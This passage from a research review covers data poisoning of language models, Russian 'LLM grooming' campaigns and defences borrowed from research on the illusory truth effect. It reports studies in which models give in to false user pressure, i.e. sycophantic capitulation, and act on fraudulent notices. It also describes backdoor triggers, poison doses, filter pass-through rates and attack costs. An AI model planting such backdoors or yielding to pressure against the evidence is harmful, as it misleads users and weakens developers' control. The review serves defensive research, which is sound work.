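| 2.7 million | 65M at 0.1%: +18.6 | 709M at 0.01%: +17.6 |
| 5.6 million | 150M at 0.1%: +20.1 | 1.3B at 0.01%: +18.7 |

The amount of poisoned text predicts the effect better than its share does. At a constant share of 0.001%, the effect grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. So a roughly fixed amount of text can also shift a preference without a trigger. The competition argument could still hold, because ordinary web text may seldom state that Renault is better than Citroen, and Graf and colleagues did not count such statements. Model size also increased with the amount of clean text, so the larger models may have offset the dilution by learning faster.

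The effect also levelled off. In the largest model, ten times as much poison raised the effect only from 18.7 to 19.0 points, and no model preferred the attacker's company in more than 74% of tests. By that stage, each of the 40 texts had appeared thousands of times, so the extra copies contained nothing new.

Well-known facts are a harder test. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poison. For the attack they call belief manipulation, the poison was invented conversations about 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones. The factual ones always favoured the wrong answer, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. The poisoned models favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did, even when the questions were worded differently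 from those in the poison. One 7-billion-parameter model replied that Texas is slightly smaller than California and made up areas for both.

These results show that planted falsehoods can overcome true statements in pretraining, but not that a small amount of text is enough. The 100 comparisons shared about 100 million tokens, or about a million each, which is more than twice the total in Souly's 250 documents. If one conversation took 50 tokens, the model read about 20,000 conversations per comparison. Zhang and colleagues did not try smaller amounts for belief manipulation. They also compared only the probabilities of two prepared answers, so the manipulation could count as successful even if the model did not use the false claim in any other task.

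A false claim about an obscure event may need far fewer repetitions. Tian and Rizoiu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model further on text about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires, but Facebook users claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Models whose further training included 100 short false passages wrote in 15 of 36 answers that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. One run with 25 passages produced the claim in 6 of 12 answers, about as often as the matching run with 100.

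Only 7 of the 15 answers gave the number 183, so the models had learned more than a repeated string. In a follow-up, models trained on passages that gave the correct number, 24, but kept the false wording about arrests still made the arson claim in 58% of answers. However, the false passages made up 1.76% of a very small training run, which gave them much more weight than they would have in pretraining.

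AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary, describes an experiment on a subject that matters more to the public. Alber, Yang and colleagues (Nature Medicine) planted false medical information in a popular training dataset, and even a small amount produced models that could endanger patients. Tian and Rizoiu note that clinicians judged the harm in the models' writing in a blinded review. This is a more realistic test than comparing two prepared answers, but a rise in harmful passages does not show how firmly a model believes any particular claim, or how many true statements in the training data contradicted that claim.

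### Limits of the fixed number

The figure of 250 comes from one simple backdoor and does not apply to every behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested backdoors designed for AI agents. After all later training, the trigger worked in at least one of 32 attempts on 20.0% of prompts when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned. When 0.01% or 0.0005% was poisoned, it did so on at most 1.4% of prompts.

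Those lower shares could still be large amounts of text. The smallest training set in the paper's additional runs had 15 billion tokens, and 0.01% of that is 1.5 million tokens, over three times what Souly and colleagues used. A complicated behaviour therefore seems to need more examples, even when it has a trigger and nothing in the training data contradicts it. But each low-dose result comes from a single run, so the threshold is uncertain.

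The amount of clean data can also affect whether poisoning works. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports finetuning experiments in which models learned to answer "Michael" to German prompts while treating other prompts normally. Qwen3-8B did not learn this at all from 5,000 poisoned examples alone, even after ten passes, and needed clean examples as well. Yet too much clean data could weaken the effect. With 500 poisoned examples, the rate of "Michael" answers fell as the average number of poisoned examples per training batch dropped below one. With 1,500, the highest rate in each run stayed between 42% and 62%, even with 400,000 clean examples. So the rule that a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough can hold across a wide range of clean dataset sizes but fail when there is too little or too much clean data.

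It is also unclear whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or the number of poisoned tokens. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar gibberish backdoor and found a clear effect when they poisoned at least 0.001% of their data, or a million tokens. The lowest dose they tested was 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens. In Souly's experiments, 168,000 tokens (100 documents) failed and 420,000 succeeded. The two thresholds are compatible in tokens, even though the conversations that Zhang and colleagues planted were much shorter than Souly's documents.

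### What survives later training

After pretraining, developers finetune a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues used supervised finetuning, then direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The planted beliefs and the gibberish backdoor survived both steps. A jailbreak backdoor was meant to make the models comply with harmful requests. It did not make them measurably less safe than clean models, though the trigger often made their answers incoherent.

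Graf's planted preferences faded much more than Zhang's, especially in larger models. Supervised finetuning alone reduced the effect of the highest dose from 18.6 points to 7.4 in the smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest. When the poison had no labels marking it as a question and answer, no effect remained in the largest model. A smaller dose cannot explain the difference, because Graf's largest model was trained on about 52 million tokens promoting a single preference. Model size doesn't explain it either, since Zhang's models were mostly larger. The finetuning data differed, but neither group tested whether that was the reason.

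Training on clean text can weaken a backdoor even when the text never contradicts it. In Souly's experiments, further clean pretraining slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and enough harmless finetuning reduced a jailbreak backdoor planted at the start of finetuning almost to zero. A model uses the same weights for many tasks, so training on one can disturb another. The competition argument is therefore a better explanation of how a model learns a backdoor than of how it loses one.

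Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked faster. When Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-turbo on 100 German questions with English answers, the backdoor's success rate fell below 30%. Similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia. This imitates safety training, which teaches harmless answers to harmful requests. It helps only if the developer knows which kind of behaviour to correct. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor in their 13-billion-parameter models would survive realistic safety training.

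False facts can be more persistent under unrelated training. Tian and Rizoiu took models that had learned false capitals and trained them further on text that didn't mention those countries. The number of answers beginning with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Only training on the true capitals corrected the direct answers. Developers therefore can't count on later training to remove a falsehood unless the new data covers the same subject.

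### The cost of an attack and the defences

If an attacker needed to control 0.1% of the training data, poisoning Souly's largest model would take 260 million tokens. The 250 documents contained about 1/600 as many. Collecting more training data gives attackers more places to plant text, so a backdoor that needs a fixed amount of text becomes easier to plant in larger models.

A document planted online may never reach a model's training data. Graf and colleagues simulated comments on real web pages and passed them through the data preparation tools for the open OLMo 3 models. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. The step that extracts plain text kept 71.9% of the simulated comments, and filters for format, language and quality kept only 5.5% of those. The chance that a comment planned for a random page would reach the training data was therefore about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would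 have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 comments.

This probably underestimates the effort needed for Souly's backdoor. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, while Souly's documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the comments were readable questions and answers instead of gibberish. Shifting a model's preferences would take more effort. The smallest dose in the table that shifted them by about ten points corresponds to over 5,000 such comments, or about four million attempted pages, and finetuning could still remove most of the effect.

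Filters would still have trouble with false claims written in ordinary language. Graf's simulated comments passed the filters almost as often as the real comments they replaced (5.5% compared with 7.2%). When a language model rewrote the data, which some developers do to improve quality, gibberish attacks disappeared but about two thirds of the planted claims remained. So the attack that needs the fewest documents is easier to remove than a plausible false claim. Graf and colleagues suggest removing user comments or filtering them separately from the rest of a page, but did not test either.

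Another defence checks a model's output instead of its training data. *Data poisoning a threat to medical LLMs*, a trade-press account of the work by Alber and colleagues, describes how biomedical knowledge graphs can verify a model's statements independently. A knowledge graph is a database of relations, such as which drug treats which disease. The check does not require finding the poisoned documents or knowing how many there were. However, it leaves the model unchanged and can only confirm relations that the database contains.

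Standard benchmarks are a poor way to detect poisoning. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, models corrupted with medical misinformation could still perform well on them. Souly's backdoored Pythia model also scored almost the same as the original on standard benchmarks, which do not contain the trigger.

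## Campaigns that publish the same claim across many websites

Propagandists can repeat a claim on a far larger scale than researchers can in a laboratory experiment, but they can't control what other text a chatbot draws on. The best-documented example is the Pravda network, a group of websites that publishes pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. Researchers disagree about how much the network has affected chatbots' answers.

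### What the Pravda network publishes

The network began in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day, according to *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). Sadeghi and Blachez work for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard counted at least 207 provably false claims across the network's 150 sites, which covered 49 countries, as Axios reported in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

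Viginum, the French government agency that exposed the network in February 2024, found that a single IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea manages it, according to Militarnyi's *Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda*. The sites look like separate outlets, with names such as NATO.News-Pravda.com and Trump.News-Pravda.com. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) describes them as aggregators that mass-translate material from other pro-Kremlin sources, so a hundred of their pages may add no more evidence than one.

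Sadeghi and Blachez believe that the network is aimed at AI models more than at human readers. They quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Researchers call it LLM grooming when someone floods the web with text so that language models pick it up. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports links to the network's material in Wikipedia articles, in the notes that users of X add to posts, and in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini.

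### How often chatbots repeated the claims

Sadeghi and Blachez audited ten chatbots by asking them questions built around 15 false stories from a Russian fake news network. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and were inconclusive in the rest, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

Alyukov and colleagues published a much lower figure, from a test they ran in April 2025. They asked four chatbots (ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2) 13 yes-or-no questions, such as whether Ukraine's president had banned the social network Truth Social. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

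Later audits fall between these results or well above them:

- The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda body under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) reports that about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims.
- NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with NewsGuard of six chatbots on 15 stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the story about three quarters of the time.
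- GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) chose claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. GDI is the Global Disinformation Index, which monitors disinformation online.

| Audit | Chatbots | Repeated the claim | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 10 | 33% | Repeating a false story |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 | 5% | Confirming a false claim |
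| Demos, July 2026 | 5 | about 17% | Supporting or amplifying a claim |
| NPR, July 2026 | 6 | about 25% | Any answer short of a full debunking |
| GDI, October 2026 | 2 | 70–71% | Repeating a claim, even with a warning |

### Why the rates differ

The choice of claims can change an audit's result as much as a year of model development. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false news claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. But NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a rate of 20% only a month earlier. Chatbots are unlikely to have become so much worse in a month, so the August claims were probably harder. NewsGuard's January 2026 audit used only ten claims, so one hard claim could have raised its rate by up to ten percentage points.

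Refusals also affect the comparison. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* quotes NewsGuard's finding that chatbots declined to answer 31% of questions in August 2024 and none a year later. So the share of answered questions with false claims rose from 26% to 35%, far less than double. Chatbots also answered a larger share of all questions without repeating the falsehood, up from 51% to 65%.

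But differences in the claims tested can't fully explain the gap between 33% and 5%. Alyukov and colleagues took five of their 13 questions from NewsGuard's report, and these produced 160 of their answers. Even if all 21 false answers had come from those five questions, the rate for those questions would have been only 13%. Alyukov's group also tested fewer chatbots, and chatbots differ widely. In NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, Claude repeated false claims in 10% of answers and Perplexity in almost half, The Decoder reports.

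The wording of the questions probably also contributed. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters and for not publishing the full set. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) tested four chatbots in five languages and found that they cited Russian state-attributed sources more often when the question was biased. Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. This criticism is harder to assess because NewsGuard had a separate category for debunked claims.

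Much of GDI's high figure comes from counting answers that repeated a claim while also challenging it. For example, GDI asked whether Russia had taken control of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it says had not happened. Claude Sonnet 5 attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. An answer like this repeats the claim but would not convince a careful reader. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral Large did so in 20%. Therefore, about 28% of all Claude's answers and 57% of all Mistral's repeated a claim without challenging it. Claude's figure is close to the average failure rate in NPR's test, which did not include Mistral.

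A single chatbot answer is also a noisy measurement. When GDI asked Mistral the Volnoye question eight times, the answers ranged from reporting no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact.

### Live search or training data

A chatbot may get a false claim from pages it has just found through search or from its training data. The audits are mostly evidence about search. The false stories in NPR's audit first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and the researchers asked about them in mid-July. The newest, such as the claim that Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in June, were almost certainly too recent to be in the training data. NPR also found that Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in answers that failed to debunk a story.

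Citations are an imperfect guide to what a chatbot has used. Of the 34 answers in Alyukov's audit that cited a Pravda site, 28 came from Copilot, and only four used the site to support the false claim. Gemini never cited the network, yet it gave 14 of the 21 false answers. It may have learned the claims in training, read them elsewhere, or accepted the question's premise. GDI found that Claude sometimes searched the web without producing citations, so a chatbot may have read pages it doesn't cite.

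None of this shows that the network has changed a model's weights. A researcher could test for that by switching search off and asking about claims the network published before the model's training cutoff, but a better test would compare two models trained with and without the network's pages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed the Pravda sites and other domains under EU sanctions from its training data. Comparing it with a second version trained with those pages left in would show whether they affect its answers.

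Laboratory evidence makes it plausible that the network's articles affect what models say about obscure claims. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false posts about Australia's bushfires, and the models repeated the claim about arson arrests. A few hundred documents can also plant a backdoor in a large model. For well-covered events, true reports in the training data would compete with the network's articles.

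Repetition across a country's media may already have influenced models through their training. NPR describes research in Nature that found models answered questions about China's government more positively in Chinese than in English. The researchers attribute this to the government's control of Chinese media, and found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. But the research concerns favourable opinions and entire national media systems, so it provides little evidence about whether a network of copied websites can make models believe a false claim.

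### What the companies have done

Google disputed NPR's method, saying many of the failed answers still gave useful context and the questions were rare. Microsoft said its answers were grounded in search results, which is little reassurance when those results are false. Meta said it filters its training data, and Anthropic said it designed Claude to point out disputed claims. In response to the Demos findings, OpenAI said it works to detect covert influence campaigns.

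Some fixes apply only to the questions that researchers reported. Microsoft's Bing no longer produces AI summaries for the failed queries that NPR shared with the company, and Google has updated some of its answers. An audit that reused those questions would therefore overstate how much the products had improved.

Automatic search summaries are still worse than full chatbots at challenging false stories. In NPR's test, ordinary search results left false stories unchallenged more often than chatbots did, but less often than the summaries did. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's failed to debunk most of theirs.

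### When one page is enough

An attacker doesn't always need a network of websites. Schneier (2026), in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a BBC journalist who published an article on his own website praising his skill at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were repeating it to people who asked about the best hot-dog-eating technology journalists. Claude did not repeat the false claim. Despite Schneier's title, the two chatbots probably found the article through live search rather than training data, because developers do not retrain their models within a day.

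The chatbots' answers sometimes included a warning that the article might be a joke. After the journalist added that it was not satire, the answers seemed to give it more weight for a while. So the wording of one page affected the answers even without additional copies.

In a medical example with more serious consequences, researchers invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in preprints, papers posted online before peer review. Several popular chatbots then told people with sore, itchy eyes that they might have it, according to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* recounts that other researchers cited the preprints in a paper in the medical journal Cureus, which later retracted it. That paper became another source for the invented disease, although it relied on the same preprints.

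Both experiments used subjects that had no competing information. No newspaper had ranked technology journalists by their hot-dog eating, and no medical textbook mentioned bixonimania. The experiments show that many copies are unnecessary in such cases, but they do not rule out that copies matter when there are competing sources.

### Many copies or no competing source

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations they found to data voids, subjects with little reliable information. They asked three questions about widely debunked claims, such as the claim that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers cited a Pravda site. Of the 160 answers to NewsGuard's five questions, 14 cited one. Of the 160 answers to five questions about details found only in Pravda stories, such as 13 supposed weapons laboratories in Armenia, 20 cited one.

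They argue that successful grooming would produce citations on all kinds of subjects. But a campaign with thousands of pages could also lose to better sources on famous subjects and win on obscure ones. A simple model of search makes this clearer:

campaign's share of the results = c × w ÷ (c × w + r)

Here c is the number of campaign pages that answer the question, r is the number of reliable pages that do, and w is the weight the search engine gives a campaign page relative to a reliable one. The table uses w = 0.02, which is an invented value.

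| Campaign pages | No reliable pages | 1 reliable page | 20 reliable pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 100% | 67% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 95% | 50% |

When there is no reliable page, the first campaign page already makes up all the results, so further copies can't increase the campaign's share. They could still make the claim look confirmed, as copied reports from several outlets did with small models in the laboratory. When there is one reliable page, the number of copies greatly affects the campaign's share. Both explanations can therefore be right. NPR reports consistent evidence from Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

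Alyukov and colleagues object that the network does not seem to target data voids, since it republishes material whether or not Western media cover the subject. But it may not need to target them, because publishing a new falsehood both creates a void and fills it. Reporters do not cover events that have not happened, so an invented event has no reliable coverage at first. An article in Lawfare argues similarly that a story can benefit from a void once it has spread through enough fringe outlets.

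A fact-check adds a reliable page, but it does not always correct chatbots' answers. The British charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about false claims both before and after the charity had written about them. Chatbots also do not always accept a claim when reliable pages about it are scarce. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts.

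For the largest recent audit, *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 9.8% of those in English and 4.0% of those in Latvian. These citations were most common on well-documented subjects, where the data-void explanation would predict few of them.

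However, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that the answers were generally factual, so data voids could still explain why chatbots repeat falsehoods. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the hostile citations, and most of the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions. Citations did not increase before the election. The researchers therefore attribute the pattern mainly to how the assistants select sources in Russian. They found a similar rate, 20.9%, for Russian-language questions about Sweden's election.

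Blocking known propaganda sites may not be enough to change the answers. GDI had Claude answer 34 questions twice, once with 191 sites blocked and once without. Claude's search returned at least one of those sites for 30 answers without the block and for one answer with it. But Claude agreed with the false claim in 10 answers in one condition and 13 in the other, too small a difference to show any effect. Claude may have found the claims copied on other sites, or the questions themselves may have suggested them.

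These audits can't separate the effect of repeating a false report from the effect of having few reliable ones, because they don't vary the two independently. Researchers could do so safely in a private search index of invented events, by combining 1, 10 or 100 copies of a false report with 0, 1 or 10 reliable reports. Publishing the false reports on the open web could lead language models to repeat them as fact, as happened with the invented disease bixonimania.

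## What reduces the effect in people, tested as a defence for models

Telling people to focus on accuracy and making them aware of the illusory truth effect can both weaken it, according to Udry and Barber's 2024 review, *The illusory truth effect*. In their meta-analysis, Ye and colleagues also found that the size of the effect depends on the instructions people receive at first exposure and on cues about whether a statement is true. Most of these measures have a rough equivalent for language models. People seem to rate familiar statements as truer because they are easier to read, but a model's answer may change for other reasons, so the equivalents may not work.

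### Judging accuracy at first exposure

In *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh had people rate statements either for interest or for truth, then rate the truth of the same statements mixed with new ones. They analysed the false statements, such as the claim that the leopard is the fastest land animal. In the last two of their four experiments, with 68 and 89 students, they also tested which relevant facts each participant knew. The table shows how much higher participants rated repeated falsehoods than new ones, on a scale from 1 to 6.

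| First rating and time of the test | Participant knew the fact | Participant did not |
|---|---|---|
| Interest, same session | +0.29 | +0.14 |
| Truth, same session | −0.12 (not significant) | +0.15 |
| Interest, two days later | +0.20 | +0.14 |
| Truth, two days later | −0.09 (not significant) | +0.17 |

Rating claims for truth first removed the effect when people knew the fact and made no difference when they didn't. This suggests that the rating works by making people search their memory. If they had just been repeating their earlier ratings, the effect should have disappeared for unfamiliar facts too. Repeating earlier ratings is a possible explanation of GPT-3's behaviour in the same kind of test. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* (Calvillo and Smelter, 2020) reports two experiments with 575 people in which early accuracy ratings also reduced the effect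 for news headlines.

A developer can likewise have a model judge a claim before using it. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, gave five models 196 false notices from invented organisations. The notices asked for passwords or payments, or announced schedule changes. A user then asked the model to act on the notice with simulated tools. In most conditions, the model first rated the notice's credibility from 1 to 7. The table shows how often the models carried out the harmful action, and how often they completed the task when the notice was genuine.

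| Model | False notice, no rating | False, rated first | False, rated first with a warning | Genuine, rated first | Genuine, rated first with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 75% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91% | 83% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 97% | 72% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 48% | 29% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

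Asking the models to rate the notice's truth before acting reduced harmful actions by 15 percentage points on average. This resembles Brashier's result but probably has a different cause. Rating truth had no effect on people who lacked relevant knowledge, and the models could not have known anything about the invented organisations. The request may have made the models consider that the notice could be false, or prompted them to look for signs of fraud, since 79 of the notices resembled familiar scams.

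The models also often acted against their own ratings. Even when they had rated a notice 3 or lower, they carried out the harmful action in 27% (Gemini) to 99% (Qwen) of cases. Reminding them of the rating helped some models, and cut Gemma-2-9B's harmful actions from 83% to 56%. Each notice appeared only once, so the experiment tests resistance to false information, not to repetition. Rerunning the experiment with one, five and twenty copies of each notice would show whether the rating still helps when a claim is repeated.

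Another option is to check the claim in a fresh context, where the model can't see the text that may have misled it. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) tried this with two small models in *Knowledge After Collapse*. Whenever a model changed its answer during a conversation, software sent the original question and a paraphrase to the same model in two new conversations. If the two answers agreed, the software returned that answer. Otherwise, it returned none.

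The check eliminated persistent false answers, but there had been only 2 in 200 cases. In another 200 cases, where the user had corrected a real mistake, the check reduced the models' correct answers from 163 to zero. The fresh conversations left out the user's correction, so the models returned to their earlier mistakes or gave inconsistent answers. In people, judging accuracy did no harm when they lacked the relevant knowledge. A check that relies only on a model's existing knowledge can prevent the model from learning anything new.

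Developers who used a model to screen training data would face a similar problem. The model could reject a document that gives Marseille as the capital of France, but it might also reject an accurate report of an election held after it was trained. Such screening is most promising for settled facts, where true documents already give the most protection.

### Warnings before and after exposure

Warning people that some statements are false reduces the effect. *Only half of what I'll tell you is true*, by Jalbert, Newman and Schwarz, reports three experiments in which the effect was more than twice as large when participants got no warning before seeing the statements. The difference was still there three to six days later. Because many laboratory studies include this warning, their results probably understate how much repetition affects people scrolling through a news feed.

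Explaining the effect to people is less reliable. Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2016), in *Unveiling the truth*, told participants about the truth effect and asked them to avoid it. In the first experiment, this made no significant difference. In the second, they added reminders and questions to make sure participants had understood, and the effect became smaller but did not disappear. They found no sign that warned participants marked down familiar statements too much.

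Warnings to models can also have that side effect. Kanaan's warning significantly reduced harmful actions in four of the five models, and unrelated text of similar length did not, so the content of the warning mattered. However, the warning also made Gemini complete far fewer legitimate tasks. The trade-off depends on how common false notices are. If 10 notices in 1,000 were false, the warning would prevent about two harmful actions by Gemini and stop it from completing about 406 legitimate tasks. For Gemma-2-27B, it would also prevent two harmful actions, but about 69 legitimate tasks would go uncompleted.

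Kanaan and colleagues also tried prebunking, which means showing people weakened examples of misinformation with refutations, so that they recognise real misinformation later. Neither of the two versions they tested on all five models reduced harmful actions more than the plain warning.

A defence against repetition should also narrow the gap between a model's ratings of repeated and new statements, not only lower both. Suppose a model rates repeated statements 5 and new ones 4, and a warning lowers the ratings to 4 and 3. The model now accepts fewer claims, but repetition still adds a full point. *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect* found that, in people, warnings specifically reduced the gain from repetition, while placing unfamiliar statements among blatantly false ones lowered the ratings of repeated and new statements alike. Experiments on warnings for models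 should therefore report both ratings, or the difference between them.

The best time for a warning may differ between models and people. Warning people before exposure makes them more sceptical when they first take in a statement. In many-shot jailbreaking, a single example of a refusal worked much better at the end of the prompt than at the start. A model processes the whole prompt before it answers, so there is no delay in which the effect of a late warning could fade.

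When a model has learned a claim in training, a warning in the prompt comes long after the exposure. Telling models trained on synthetic documents that they had learned something false barely lowered their belief in it. Slocum and colleagues also report that this training still implanted false beliefs when the models knew about the technique. This is a little like explaining the truth effect to people, which doesn't eliminate it. However, a model that knows how developers implant false beliefs may still not know which of its own beliefs they implanted.

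### Labelling falsehoods in the training data

Labelling the false documents in training data would be the equivalent of giving people an early warning. Labels have a mixed record in people. Brashier and colleagues cite research in which repetition raised belief even in claims tagged as false. They also cite Pennycook and colleagues, who showed that tagging some false news stories makes the untagged ones seem more accurate. A model trained on partly labelled data could similarly learn to treat unlabelled documents as true, which would make it more likely to believe any falsehood the labellers missed.

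A more basic problem is how models learn from text. Training on the sentence "It is false that the capital of France is Marseille" makes "Marseille" more probable after "the capital of France is". The model could learn that this holds only after "It is false that", but nothing in the sentence prevents "Marseille" from also becoming more probable when a user later asks for the capital of France.

A small experiment supports this concern. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, trained models on statements linking meaningless names to famous people, such as that "xyz" is Cleopatra. In one version, some statements said "is" and others "is not". When asked directly whom a name referred to, the models' answers reflected the "is" statements more than the "is not" statements. But on questions about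 the person, such as where they had lived, the two kinds of statement had similar effects. A denial can therefore leave some of the same associations as an assertion. Slocum and colleagues also report that synthetic documents could implant a belief even when marked as false.

Training a model to respond to falsehoods seems to work better than training it on labelled documents. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) finetuned four small models on 1,611 fact-checked false claims, each paired with a correction, and 30,609 ordinary questions with true answers. On average, the models then rejected 76.0% of unseen false claims, up from 45.8%. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 40.1% to 52.5%, while general knowledge hardly changed.

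The resistance carried over only partly to other subjects. A model trained on false health claims alone rejected 84.2% of new health falsehoods, 68.5% of scientific ones and 61.8% of political ones. Increasing the share of false claims from 5% to 20% of the data raised Mistral-7B's rejection rate from 79.0% to 85.0%, but lowered its general knowledge score by another 2.7 points.

The rejection rate is hard to interpret on its own, because a model that rejected every claim would score 100%. All the claims in the added material were false, so the models may partly have learned to distrust anything that looks like a claim. The better TruthfulQA scores suggest that such general distrust doesn't fully explain the result. Raza and colleagues list the rejection of legitimate requests as a topic for future study. To measure selectivity, they would need to add true claims written in the same style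 as the false ones.

Kanaan and colleagues included such a comparison in their training experiment, finetuning two models on 249 false notices paired with refusals and 249 genuine notices paired with the right action. The models then carried out fewer harmful actions when tested on real scams and false claims from archives, but they also did somewhat less legitimate work. The protection was weaker when the models did not rate the message first, and without the rating, the size of Llama's protection varied between training runs. Neither experiment repeated the false claims many times elsewhere in the training data, so it is unclear how many corrections a developer would need to counter a campaign.

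### Correcting a model that has accepted a falsehood

People often keep part of a false belief after it is corrected, partly because the correction has to mention the claim and so makes it more familiar. Small models may have a more serious problem with the opposite, since they can accept almost any correction, including a wrong one.

Dutta and colleagues designed their main experiment to separate accepting a false answer from keeping it. They started with 1,500 factual questions and used only those that a model answered correctly when asked in two wordings. A simulated user then contradicted the model, asserted a particular false answer, repeated it insistently and finally appealed to authority. As soon as the model adopted the false answer, the researchers saved the conversation so that they could continue it in several ways and compare the results.

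Under pressure, Llama 3.2 3B adopted the false answer in 95.8% of eligible cases and Qwen 3.5 9B in 55.4%. Six larger models, tested on a separate set of 300 questions, did so in 4% to 22% of cases. The rate also depended on how the pressure was worded. Twelve other single-message scripts misled three small models 13 to 29 percentage points less often on average than a standard contradiction did.

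Models could usually still produce the correct answer after they had given in. In one set of 46 cases, Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly 16 times when the whole conversation stayed in the prompt, and 42 times when only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement remained. The Qwen and DeepSeek models showed no reliable difference between the two conditions, and often returned to the correct answer even with the full conversation in the prompt.

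A model that doesn't return to the right answer may be refusing or hedging rather than still asserting the wrong one. In an earlier set of 126 cases across five models, with the full conversation in view, 68 answers were correct, 20 repeated the false claim and 36 were refusals or hedges. A score that counts only correct answers would treat those 36 as persistent false beliefs.

The researchers then tested corrections in 115 conversations in which one of three small models had adopted a false answer. When the user stated the true answer without giving evidence, the model was right in 108 cases. When the user asserted a false answer but attached a verified passage that contradicted it, the model was right in only 24. Models that had not been misled beforehand did no better when given a false correction with the same kind of evidence, answering correctly in 22 of 115 cases.

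The models therefore seem to have followed the user's latest assertion more than the evidence, though the evidence had some effect. By a looser automatic count, the models gave the right answer in 7 of the 115 misled conversations after an unsupported false correction and in 33 when the contradictory passage was attached. All three models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models may judge such passages better.

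Given these results, correction is a less useful defence than its success rate suggests. It works when the person correcting the model is right and has the last word, but an attacker can use the same method. Asking the question again in a new conversation also gave 108 correct answers out of 115 and didn't require anyone to know the truth, but it worked because the researchers had chosen questions the models could already answer.

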